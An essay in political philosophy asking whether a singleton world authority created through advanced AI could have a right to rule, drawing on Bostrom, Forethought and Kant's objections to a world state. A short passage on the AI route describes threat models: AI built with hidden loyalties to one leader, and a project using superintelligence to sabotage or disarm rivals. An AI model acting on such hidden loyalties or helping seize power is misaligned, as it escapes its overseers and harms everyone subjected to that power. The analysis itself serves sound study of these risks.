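# Could a single world authority created by advanced AI be legitimate?

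## What a singleton is, and what it would mean for one to be legitimate

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough that nothing can threaten its supremacy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to discuss the long-term future of humanity. A world government without rivals would be a singleton, and so would a machine that kept the peace from the background. A large enough lead in artificial intelligence (AI) might give one company, state or alliance this kind of power. Political philosophers ask whether a state has a right to rule its people. The same question applies to a singleton, whose subjects would have nowhere else to go.

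### Bostrom's definition and hypothesis

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the top agency in a singleton would have at least two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency that seldom used these powers would still qualify. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

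Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks, provided that no other entity was powerful enough to thwart its plans. Some of his examples have no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. He also imagines a self-enforcing moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people have joined and can monitor compliance, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join as well. Such a code would be a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society.

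So world government is only one type of singleton. A singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might control only a few background conditions, such as security, so that its subjects hardly noticed it. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. But asking who gave a singleton the right to rule makes much more sense when it is a dictator or a machine than when it is a set of values that everybody already holds. The arguments about legitimacy therefore apply mainly to singletons with an identifiable agency that can coerce people, though holdouts who give in to a self-enforcing code might also have a complaint.

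The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". One of his reasons was that people have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, regional alliances and international bodies, and the trend, if it continues, points to a single unit at the top. He also argued that surveillance with reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might all make a singleton easier to form, and that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. He allowed that wider use of cryptography might work against the kinds of singleton that depend on strong central control.

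The historical argument is the weaker one. International organisations have added a layer above the state in some sense, but none of them can put down a threat from a major power, as the definition requires. Wealth is also still fairly dispersed. No country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If the hypothesis is true, technology will probably be the main reason.

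### The route through AI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, gives reasons why the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. AGI is roughly AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.

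A singleton created by AI would begin with control inside the project that builds the AI. Aligning an AI means making it reliably act as some person intends or some document specifies, and the builders have to choose the document. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over unclear passages and proposed changes. By default, the board would then control the behavior of the project's AGI and its successors.

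This can fail if alignment doesn't work, and the board might lose control even if it does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their own researchers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that the head of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal to himself alone, or that someone could build in secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect. Forethought also worries that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the AGI exists. A singleton could still emerge after any of these failures, but one person or the machine itself would rule instead of the board.

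An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. The case for expecting one is partly arithmetical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. It attributes the AI growth to three factors. The computing power behind notable training runs had been rising about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training added perhaps another threefold. Together, these multiply to more than thirtyfold a year. Once AI research labour is comparable to the human total, the combined effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse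 expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

If the explosion is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means sufficient for complete world domination. Forethought suggests this might involve, for example, automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very fast, disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and keeping everyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. The note rightly describes this as speculative.

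Progress might run into bottlenecks, and competitors might catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less of a speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and an army has to be manufactured as well as designed. Outsiders who supply a project's chips or factories also have leverage over it. Theft could narrow a lead too. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trains an AI that outdoes human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But stolen weights need computers to run on, and Avi Parrack, in an article for Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

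Governments are the other obstacle, and how much they matter depends on who runs the project. A private company faces its own government, which starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A project led by one government avoids that problem, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments would give the most countries a say, but it would also be the hardest for the rest of the world to stop, because it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

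If the project gets through all this, Forethought holds that it will reach a point where it determines what happens next for the world. It might keep its power, or give power back by publishing its models for anyone to use or by handing the weights to political leaders. An earlier event could take that choice away, such as a government seizing the project, or the parties signing an agreement to share power that they could still enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. A coup is another possibility. In a post presenting their report, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might be to take over the leading AI country first. Even a project that freely gave its power away at once would have made a decision on behalf of everyone without asking them.

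*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by Stefan Torges of Forethought, writing as nonplus, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can notice such a company's rise in advance and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader working with a leading AI company. These estimates are rough, since they combine intuition with a simple model. They also differ from the probability of a singleton, because the small group could include rivals who divide the world between them, and because they leave out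 a singleton governed by a large democratic coalition.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same month, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and hard to contain in internal tests, though these do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

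### The route by agreement

A singleton could also form slowly. Bostrom suggests that broad support for one might build if the world needs it to solve coordination problems and those problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations, which he calls the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. He also grants that if a singleton's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, enlightened resistance might keep one from forming.

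The main difference between the routes is whether agreement comes before power. States that negotiate a world authority can bargain, refuse, or withdraw, and the authority never has more power than they have agreed to give it. On the AI route, the authority gains power first, and any agreement comes later, from people who can no longer refuse. But the negotiated route may be less likely. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, mentions a single world-state only as the "unlikely limit" of a process in which states choose to merge, and he observes that no state dares to give up its power for fear that others would take its population and territory. Mixed cases are also possible, such as a treaty that sets up a joint AI project which then outgrows the treaty.

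### What legitimacy means

A singleton would be legitimate if it had the moral right to rule, which is a separate matter from whether one will form. Pettit prefers to speak of whether a state is morally justified in how it exercises its monopoly of power, and he derives any right to rule from that justification. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. He thinks a legitimate government's subjects may contest its laws, but must do so within the system and not try to bring the system down. This duty is narrower than the traditional duty to obey. Even so, it would be a lot to ask of a singleton's subjects, because nobody anywhere would be entitled to work for its overthrow.

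"Legitimacy" has another meaning in social science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts the moral concept with that of the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. Such belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit does, but it cannot settle whether a singleton has the right to rule. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, and a regime that could make people believe in it would meet Weber's definition however it treated them. The political theorist David Beetham amended the definition so that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. That helps only if the regime has not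 shaped those beliefs as well.

Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers disagree about how far. John Rawls holds that legitimacy is the weaker demand, because institutions can be legitimate and yet unjust, but just institutions are always legitimate. Pettit denies that just institutions are always legitimate. He holds that a social order may be just in broad outline while the state that imposes it is illegitimate, because it imposes the order in the wrong way. If a superintelligence set up a perfectly just world without asking anyone, a follower of Pettit could accept that the result was just and still deny that the machine had any right to bring it about. To deny that right, a follower of Rawls would have to show that institutions imposed like that were not fully just.

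Philosophers disagree about whether being useful can give a ruler legitimacy. A. John Simmons, a philosopher in the tradition of John Locke, separates the question of whether having a state is better than having none from the question of whether a particular state has a right to rule particular people. If having a state is better, the state is justified, but on his view only people's actual consent makes it legitimate. Joseph Raz's theory gives usefulness a larger role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A sufficiently wise singleton might easily meet that standard. But if Simmons's distinction is right, a successful argument that only a singleton could prevent some catastrophe could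 still leave open who, if anyone, may rule.

Pettit also objects that if benefits were enough for legitimacy, a benevolent despot would be legitimate, which the republican tradition in political thought has long found absurd. The despot's subjects suffer from domination, which means being subject to a power that you do not control and that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. A kind master dominates his slaves just as a cruel one does, since they can do as they like only while he allows it.

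Exit is the ability to leave a political order for another one outside its control. An external check is a power outside an authority that can resist, overtake, replace or shame it. People in most states have at least a little of both. Bostrom counts the loss of such protections among the main drawbacks of a singleton that turns out badly.

How a ruler gained power is a different question from how it uses power. Locke cared about both. Rawls, reading him, distinguishes "originating consent", which sets up a political authority, from "joining consent", which bears on the continuing assessment of how a regime performs. Allen Buchanan, writing about when other states should recognise a new one, requires that it protect basic human rights, treat outsiders properly and not have come about through usurpation. For Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, a sovereign whom people obey because he threatened them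 is as legitimate as one they set up by covenant, as long as he protects them. David Hume pointed out that almost every existing state began in violence. Anyone who rejects an AI-made singleton only because of how it began may therefore have to reject most governments too.

Pettit's theory does not address whether states ought to exist. He argues that history has left the world divided into states and that no agent can undo this, so the question is only speculative. How a given state ought to use its power is a practical question, because people can make the state change. The argument is reversed for a singleton. Nobody has built one yet, so people can still decide whether there should be one, but once it exists they may be unable to change how it behaves.

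## Kant's case against a world state

The best-known philosophical argument against creating a world state is Immanuel Kant's. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that a single power ruling the world would destroy freedom and then collapse into anarchy. Yet in the same essay he also wrote that reason requires states to form a world republic. Scholars still disagree about how the two claims fit together. This matters here because Kant may have objected to every supreme world authority, or only to those that arise in the wrong way.

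### The argument of *Perpetual Peace*

Kant starts from the law of nations, which presupposes many independent neighbouring states. He accepts that such states live in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting, unless a federation keeps the peace between them. He still prefers this condition to a "universal monarchy", in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them, because laws lose force as a government extends its reach, and a "soulless despotism", once it has rooted out the seed of good, sinks into anarchy.

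Kant defines despotism as a way of governing. In a republic, the power that makes the laws is separate from the power that carries them out. A despot carries out laws he made himself, and so puts his private will in place of the public's. A king can therefore govern in a republican way if he keeps the two powers separate, and a democracy that combines them is despotic.

Kant had described the same decline two years earlier, in a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). Every state that hopes to conquer a neighbour is working towards a world monarchy, he wrote, and under such a monarchy freedom would disappear, followed by virtue, taste and learning. Once this "monster" has swallowed its neighbours, it breaks up through rebellion and disunion. The small states that emerge then start conquering one another again instead of forming a league. Kant still thought war was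 a less incurable evil than universal autocracy.

Kant did not expect a world state to succeed. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he says that nature keeps peoples apart through different languages and religions. These differences provoke hatred and provide excuses for war, but as civilisation advances, people come to agree more on principles. The peace that follows rests on an "equilibrium in liveliest competition", whereas a despot gets peace by weakening everyone.

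Kant gives little evidence that laws weaken with distance. In another essay, *On the Common Saying* (1793), he remarks that overgrown states have fallen into despotism more than once, but he names none in that passage. He also predicts both that a world power would become despotic and that it would not last, but either prediction could be true without the other. A singleton can by definition put down internal threats, so a world monarchy that fell to rebels would have stopped being a singleton. The prediction about despotism bears more directly on whether a singleton could have the right to rule.

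### The world republic as an ideal

Elsewhere in the essay, Kant says that states can leave their lawless condition only as individuals do, by giving up their wild freedom and accepting public laws backed by force. They would then form a state of nations that would grow to include every people on Earth. But he says states do not want this, so in place of "the positive idea of a world republic" he offers its "negative surrogate", a voluntary league that protects its members' freedom but cannot coerce them. He admits that war could still break out at any time.

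Many commentators have found this inconsistent. Kant wrote *On the Common Saying* to attack the excuse that a principle is right in theory but useless in practice, and here he seems to make the same excuse. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, defends him by distinguishing people who have no state from states that have no world authority. Kant thinks that any legal order is better than none, so people without any law gain when others force them into a state, even a bad one. But states already have law inside them, and if the strongest states forced the rest into a union, they could wipe out rights that the citizens of weaker states already enjoy. This is how Kleingeld understands Kant's cryptic remark that states have outgrown the right of others to force them under a wider constitution.

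On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's basic objection is that outsiders who force a state into a larger union override its people, even if they do it for the people's own good. Kant thinks of a state as, ideally, a union of people who give themselves their own laws. If his basic objection were the risk of a bad outcome, he would have to approve when a group of free republics forced a brutal dictatorship into a decent federation, and he does not. The dictator's subjects may badly want to be rid of him and still not want to join the federation that offers to remove him. Kleingeld mentions the failed attempts of revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to impose their own versions of republicanism or democracy on other countries.

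So Kant can hold that a world republic is the right goal and that nobody may force states into it. The permitted way to get there is the league, which he pictured as a congress where states bring their complaints for arbitration. With fewer wars, states can spend more on education and reform. Reformed states are less eager to fight, and their peoples might eventually choose a federation with real powers. Kant once guessed that this would take thousands of years. Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states keep a voluntary treaty only while none of them has both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld replies that the league can be worth having if arbitration prevents, delays or shortens some wars. That seems right, but it does not show that the league would ever lead to anything stronger.

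Kant also applied his objection about size to the ideal of perpetual peace, not only to an empire. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that a state of nations that grew too large could not govern itself or protect its members, and that having several such unions would bring back war. He concluded that people can never fully achieve perpetual peace, though they have a duty to keep approaching it.

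### What Kant rejected

Kleingeld argues that Kant's passage about soulless despotism applies to an empire that absorbs other states, not to a federation of states. She notes that Kant did not criticise the creation of the United States, which he should have done if he opposed every transfer of sovereignty to a higher level. She also denies that he thought a state of states was more likely to be despotic than its member states.

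Arthur Ripstein, in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021), connects the passage with colonialism. Oxford University Press describes the book as starting from the difference between governing through words and governing through force, and colonial rule is clearly government through force. Kant condemned it, writing that European trading states had treated the inhabitants of America and the Spice Islands as nothing, and had brought troops into India on the pretext of setting up trading posts.

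Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, rejects both readings. Kant conceded that most states began in violence but did not conclude that they were all despotic. Whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. Fang therefore takes Kant to be worried about how a world state would govern once it existed, however it came about, and tries to explain why Kant thought single states could reform themselves but had less hope that a world state could.

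Kant distrusted rulers. He thought people need a master to stop them from abusing their freedom, but any master will be another human being with the same fault, and power will corrupt his judgement. A good constitution is not enough, since the people's representatives may abuse their power too. According to Fang, Kant put his hope in a public that can speak freely, learns to judge laws for itself and dares to oppose bad ones. A ruler who can foresee general opposition has a reason to hold back. Ordinary people join in partly from love of honour and partly because they come to see how the state affects their interests.

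In a world state these motives would be weak. The rulers would be far away, and laws for the whole planet would be so abstract that few people could tell what difference they made. Public debate might shrink to a few intellectuals, whom a ruler could safely ignore. Local self-government would not help much either, because Kant's sovereign delegates power to local authorities, and they have no right to resist the sovereign. A world state would also have no rival states. In a 1786 essay, Kant called the danger of war the only thing that still moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be mighty and enterprise does not produce wealth without freedom.

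Parts of this account are weak. Fang cites a review of research which found that people participate less in politics in larger communities, but the review compared municipalities, and the pattern may not hold for the whole planet. The point about local authorities applies to a centralised state, but less to a federation whose members keep their own powers. The point about war is a problem for Kant as well, since his league is supposed to end war. He would have to say that peaceful competition can also restrain rulers, as his phrase about equilibrium suggests.

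Still, Fang is right that Kant's stated reason concerns size. If laws lose force as a government extends its reach, they do so whether it grows by conquest or by treaty. In *On the Common Saying*, Kant also fears despotism from a constitution that states enter because constant wars have driven them to it, which does not involve one state absorbing the others. Ripstein's reading, at least as Fang reports it, fits Kant's hatred of colonialism but does not explain why laws should weaken with distance.

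Kleingeld's account of what Kant rejected has more textual support, though. In both *Perpetual Peace* and the *Religion*, Kant writes of one power overcoming its neighbours, and in the *Religion* he contrasts the result with a "republic of federated free nations". He says that a league must stand in for the world republic because states do not want the republic, and he does not say there that it would be despotic. That passage is hard to reconcile with Fang's conclusion that for Kant even a voluntary and republican world state would be undesirable in practice.

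The most plausible view combines the two. Forcing a people into a world state wrongs them regardless of the results, and a centralised world state is dangerous even if its members joined voluntarily. A government or company that used a lead in AI to impose its rule would therefore wrong the people it subjected, even if it then ruled well. The same is true of a group of governments that imposed its rule on the rest. Thomas Carson, a critic of Kant, suggested in 1988 that the great powers could agree on a world state and compel the other countries to join. Kleingeld answers that the citizens of those countries would then lose their political autonomy.

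### Rawls, Waltz and Arendt

John Rawls borrowed Kant's objection in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his theory of how free and decent societies should treat one another. He writes that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. His ideal world therefore consists of independent peoples who may set up cooperative bodies.

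Kleingeld objects that Rawls relies on Kant's reasons instead of giving his own. Those reasons count against an empire, so Rawls needs a separate argument against a voluntary federation. She also thinks his ideal is incomplete. Rawls expects well-ordered peoples to have no reason to fight, but even law-abiding peoples can disagree about what justice requires. A common body could settle such disputes only if it could enforce its rulings, which would make it something like a federation.

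Rawls also changed the structure of the argument. Kant thought despotism would come first and lead to anarchy, while Rawls treated the two as alternatives, so a world government that avoided one could still suffer the other. This makes his version harder to rebut by pointing to better technology. Better administration might hold a fragile empire together, but the empire could still be despotic.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave a different argument for keeping power divided among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A world authority would need enough strength to protect its members from one another, and the stronger it became, the more reason they would have to fight for control of it. An attempt at world government could then lead to a worldwide civil war. Independent states have no such central authority to fight over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's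 *World Government* (2006) cites Waltz for a related fear, that a world government might become an inescapable tyranny that made humanity serve its interests, and that opposition to it might set off endless civil wars.

Waltz's argument, like Kant's, relies partly on weakness at the centre, since he doubted that a new world authority could gather the resources to hold such a disunited system together. Hannah Arendt's objection would apply just as strongly to a world government that worked perfectly. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she wrote that a single force with a monopoly of the means of violence, and no other sovereign power to check it, would be a nightmare of tyranny and the end of political life as we know it. She thought that politics depends on plurality and mutual limits, and that a citizen is always a citizen of one country among others. How much outside powers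 restrain a government is partly a question of evidence, to be settled in the arguments about exit and rivalry.

### What AI changes

The governments Kant knew sent their orders by horse or ship and could not see what distant officials did with them. Some of his modern critics, as Kleingeld notes, had already answered his point about size by appealing to technology. Capable AI would make that answer much stronger. It could publish each law in every language, apply one interpretation to every case, check the work of officials, and replace many of them, so that distance would do little to weaken the law.

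In his *Anthropology*, which Fang quotes, Kant sorts political conditions by whether they contain law, freedom and force. Anarchy has law and freedom without force, despotism has law and force without freedom, barbarism has force alone, and a republic has all three. AI administration would add force, which makes anarchy less likely but does not determine whether the subjects are free, so the government could be a republic or a despotism.

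If a government can protect its members at any distance, Kant loses the reason he gave in the *Metaphysics of Morals* for calling perpetual peace unachievable, which helps supporters of a world republic. But he also relied on the weakness of distant government to end a world despotism, expecting its laws to lose their force, rebels to succeed and the state to break up. A despot whose laws kept their force could avoid that collapse, though this doesn't establish that AI would make such a regime permanent.

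Tyranny might also be more likely to arise, because AI may help rulers more than the public. Fang expects technology to solve the problem of governing at a distance but not the problem of participation, since rulers have more motive and more resources to use new tools than individuals do. An AI assistant could make distant politics less abstract by explaining to each person how a proposed world law would affect them. But it would be much harder to persuade people that taking part is worthwhile when each is one among billions.

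Replacing officials with AI raises a further problem. Kant thought that monarchies could reform more easily than democracies without separate powers. Fang explains that this is because a monarch cannot govern a country alone and has to publish rules to guide the people he relies on. Even his private wishes therefore take on a fixed public form that later reformers can build on. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed him directly could make a law, carry it out himself case by case, and change it whenever he liked, which is very close to what Kant meant by despotism. Publishing the AI's instructions and making them hard to alter might partly serve the purpose that rules for officials used to serve.

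If machines did most of the work, AI could also let a ruler be rich and powerful without free subjects. That would weaken the part of Kant's case for separate states that relies on competition to make rulers grant freedom. Two rival dictators with automated economies might compete fiercely without having to free anyone. But each could still resist the other or take in people who fled, whereas a world state would have no neighbour to do either.

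The prediction of anarchy still has some force. Rawls expected strife because peoples want to govern themselves, and efficient administration would not remove that wish. Rebels might have their own AI, and rulers could still quarrel over control of the state's systems, much as Waltz feared.

Kant thought a government could be despotic even if it had good intentions. He described a government that treats its subjects like children and decides for them how they should be happy as "the greatest despotism thinkable." An AI administration that looked after everyone well but gave them no say in how it did so would fit that description.

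## The case that a democratic world government would be rightful

Kant's objections do not rule out a world republic that peoples join freely. Some contemporary philosophers go further and hold that people everywhere have a claim to one. They argue that everyone whom a power coerces or deeply affects should have an equal say in how that power is used. Since much of that power now crosses borders, they conclude that people in different countries must have an equal say over it.

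The idea of a democratic world government is as old as Kant's essay. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian who sat in the French revolutionary Convention, held that only humankind as a whole could be sovereign. He wanted a legislature with members elected from every part of the world.

### How a singleton could be democratic

*The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2024) describes a world state that can make binding rules on important matters, enforce them and raise taxes. Adults choose its key officials in free, fair and frequent elections, and they can organise, speak freely and get information from independent sources. Any population that chooses its representatives in fair elections may join on equal terms. The state is federal, with a constitution that reserves most decisions for national and local governments, and the world government cannot take those powers.

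A democratic singleton could let an opposition party remove the government and still put down any threat to its own supremacy, because that supremacy belongs to its institutions and not to the people who hold office in them. A party that wins an election replaces the ministers but leaves the parliament, the courts and the military chain of command in place. The singleton could therefore permit every kind of opposition except the kind that builds a rival power, such as a region that raises an army in order to secede. Ministers might still blur this distinction and treat a strong opposition as a threat to the state.

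Federalism is harder to fit into the definition of a singleton. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that sovereignty is indivisible. He holds that states will fall back into lawlessness unless the world government can decide which level handles a question and enforce that decision. Thomas Pogge thinks that the world level could have final authority on some matters and states on others. His scheme would still be a singleton if all the levels, acting under common rules, count as one agency, which Bostrom's broad use of the word probably allows. If they do not, the most decentralised world republics are not singletons, and the case for them is not a case for a singleton.

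### Who should have a say

In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy*, Valentini bases democracy on equal respect. People who respect one another still disagree about how to run a society, and giving each of them a say treats them all as capable of directing their own lives. Philosophers have two main accounts of who should have a say.

On one account, everyone whom a law coerces should have a say in making it. This must include people whom a state coerces but does not recognise as its subjects. Otherwise, a state could deny refugees a say by refusing to recognise them. Arash Abizadeh applies the principle to borders. He argues that border controls restrict the freedom of everyone in the world, so everyone has a claim to take part in setting limits on them. Eric Cavallero makes a related point about the international rules on contracts and investment, which determine who owns what and who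 may enforce that ownership.

David Miller objects that a border only prevents people from doing one thing and does not force them to do another. Valentini replies that tax law could equally be said only to prevent people from keeping their income, and nobody thinks this exempts it from democratic control. The reply succeeds against Miller's distinction, but it does not show that being kept out of one of nearly two hundred countries limits a person as much as living under that country's laws.

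The other account gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. A nuclear power station near a border doesn't coerce the people on the other side, but it may matter more to them than many laws that do coerce them. Without limits, this principle is absurd. Robert Nozick pointed out that a rejected suitor has no right to vote on whom his beloved marries. Valentini therefore restricts it to important interests and to decisions that a democracy may properly take. Decisions about climate change, trade and finance still qualify, and they affect nearly everyone.

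Global decisions do not affect everyone equally, however. Thomas Christiano argues that equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes over time, and the inhabitants of the Maldives have far more at stake in climate policy than the British do. Valentini answers, following Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, that each person's say should be proportional to their stake. This preserves the case for global democracy, but the case no longer supports equal votes on every question. A parliament with general powers could hardly reweight its votes for each bill. Defenders of such a parliament would do better to argue that stakes even out across many decisions, which is plausible for some populations but doubtful for small island states.

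The argument so far supports giving people everywhere a say in global decisions, which separate democratic bodies for trade, climate and migration might provide. Valentini leaves the choice of institutions open. Hans Leander explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Book review* that Koenig-Archibugi prefers a single world state because people's views on one issue depend on what happens on another. For example, voters in a poor country might accept strict emission limits only in return for better terms of trade, and two separate bodies could not easily offer them that bargain.

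Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, adds that states are biased judges because they favour their own citizens and presume that their own actions are just. He concludes that core rights are unlikely to be secure for everyone without much deeper integration and, eventually, a democratic world government. Other supporters rely less on rights. Bummel, a campaigner for a world parliament, finds Cabrera's case convincing but would begin the argument with the survival of civilisation. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) wants an elected world parliament to hold the world government responsible, yet he calls its democratic form secondary to saving humanity. This argument from necessity could also justify an undemocratic government.

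### Domination without a world state

The republican objection to domination gives some philosophers a different reason to want a world state. A weak country that keeps its independence only because a strong one leaves it alone is already dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that Pettit counts corporations and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, as well as other states, as possible dominators. Cécile Laborde stresses that powerful states also build their advantage into the rules of trade, where it persists without further threats.

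The United Nations does not remove this problem. When it was founded, the jurist Hans Kelsen observed that the Security Council veto put the five permanent members above the organisation's law and gave it "the mark of an autocratic regime". Democracies can dominate outsiders too, and James Bohman compares them to gated communities whose members rule over the people they keep outside. If all this is right, defenders of the present system have to justify keeping it, just as advocates of a world state have to justify creating one.

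The two broad remedies are to make countries so nearly equal in power that none is at another's mercy, and to put an authority above them that they all control. Nobody knows how to make Tuvalu as powerful as China, so some republicans conclude that only a world state would work. Catherine Lu suggests that, under globalisation, states may need one to govern themselves effectively. Pettit considers a world state infeasible and would rather have weak states form blocs and work through international agencies. His remedy depends on the blocs being strong enough to resist stronger states, which they would not be if one country gained a decisive lead in AI. Republicans therefore have a reason to want shared control of the technology before anyone gains such a lead.

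Still, the injustice of the present system does not prove that a world state would be better. Miriam Ronzoni, whom Koenig-Archibugi discusses, thinks republicans disagree because each author tends to stress only one or two of their three aims, which are to bring informal power under rules, to avoid concentrating power too much, and to keep citizens active and vigilant. A world state looks strong on the first aim and weak on the second. A weak people would gain only if it really shared in controlling the world state. Otherwise it would have one master instead of several who sometimes obstruct one another.

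### Could there be a world public?

The political scientist Robert Keohane argues that the world lacks the kind of public democracy needs, because its people have no sense of common destiny and do not habitually discuss policy together. Valentini accepts that global democracy would not work today. She imagines a democratic climate organisation voting that polluters must pay, which would require the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. The United States would almost certainly refuse. Support for democracy is also uneven. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project.

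Valentini denies that these conditions are permanent. Most citizens of a large democracy are strangers and feel no great solidarity. India and Canada are stable democracies despite deep differences of language and religion. Members of the European Parliament have for some time voted mainly with their party rather than their country, so supranational politics can divide people along lines other than nationality. As she acknowledges, all these cases are much smaller than the world. Each also grew out of institutions that already existed.

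In *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*, Koenig-Archibugi (2025) trained a machine-learning model on 120 years of data to find which features of countries predict the survival of democracy. He then applied it to a hypothetical country with the diversity, inequality and other features of the whole world. The model predicted that democracy there would be about as likely to survive in the long run as the average democracy since 1900.

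This is good evidence against the claim that a diverse and unequal world state must become a tyranny. But every country in the data had neighbours, so the model could not estimate the effect of having none, as a world state would. The average is not very reassuring either, since many democracies have collapsed since 1900, and some recovered only with help from abroad.

Tännsjö has come to think that a world state might have to come before a global public. In his 2008 book he proposed a gradual path through the United Nations, which he now considers too slow. A global despotism would at least create a political body for people to democratise. Anyone who believes in a right to an equal say has trouble accepting this, because nobody would have that say until the despot chose to share power.

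Forethought instead tentatively favours a coalition of democracies. It calculates that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. This is a reasonable way to measure how many moral outlooks influence a decision, but it does not answer the people left out. They object to being ruled by others without a vote, and their objection is no weaker when the rulers are numerous.

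Even with a vote, each person would have only one in eight billion, a share eighty times smaller than in an electorate of a hundred million. Robert Dahl and Christiano worry that citizens would have little reason to study such complex problems when their own votes count for so little. But a single vote hardly ever decides a national election either, and everyone's share would shrink equally. Valentini answers that parties can digest the information for voters, as they do within countries, and that groups such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International already do part of this work. Parties would reduce how much voters need to know, but would do less to make people care about distant politics, which was Fang's concern about participation.

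### Permanent minorities

Equal votes do not help a group that is always outvoted. Cabrera notes that this problem remains in accounts that extend democracy beyond the state. Michael Walzer fears that a global state would threaten whole ways of life, because he thinks it would not allow the degree of separation that some cultures and most orthodox religions need.

Koenig-Archibugi replies, in Leander's summary, that the evidence for permanent exclusion is thin, and that an elected world parliament would give more minorities a voice than a league of governments does. The reply is persuasive for minorities within countries, because a group that opposes its own government has no delegate at the United Nations but could elect members of a world parliament. It is less persuasive for a large region whose people differ from most of humanity on some lasting question.

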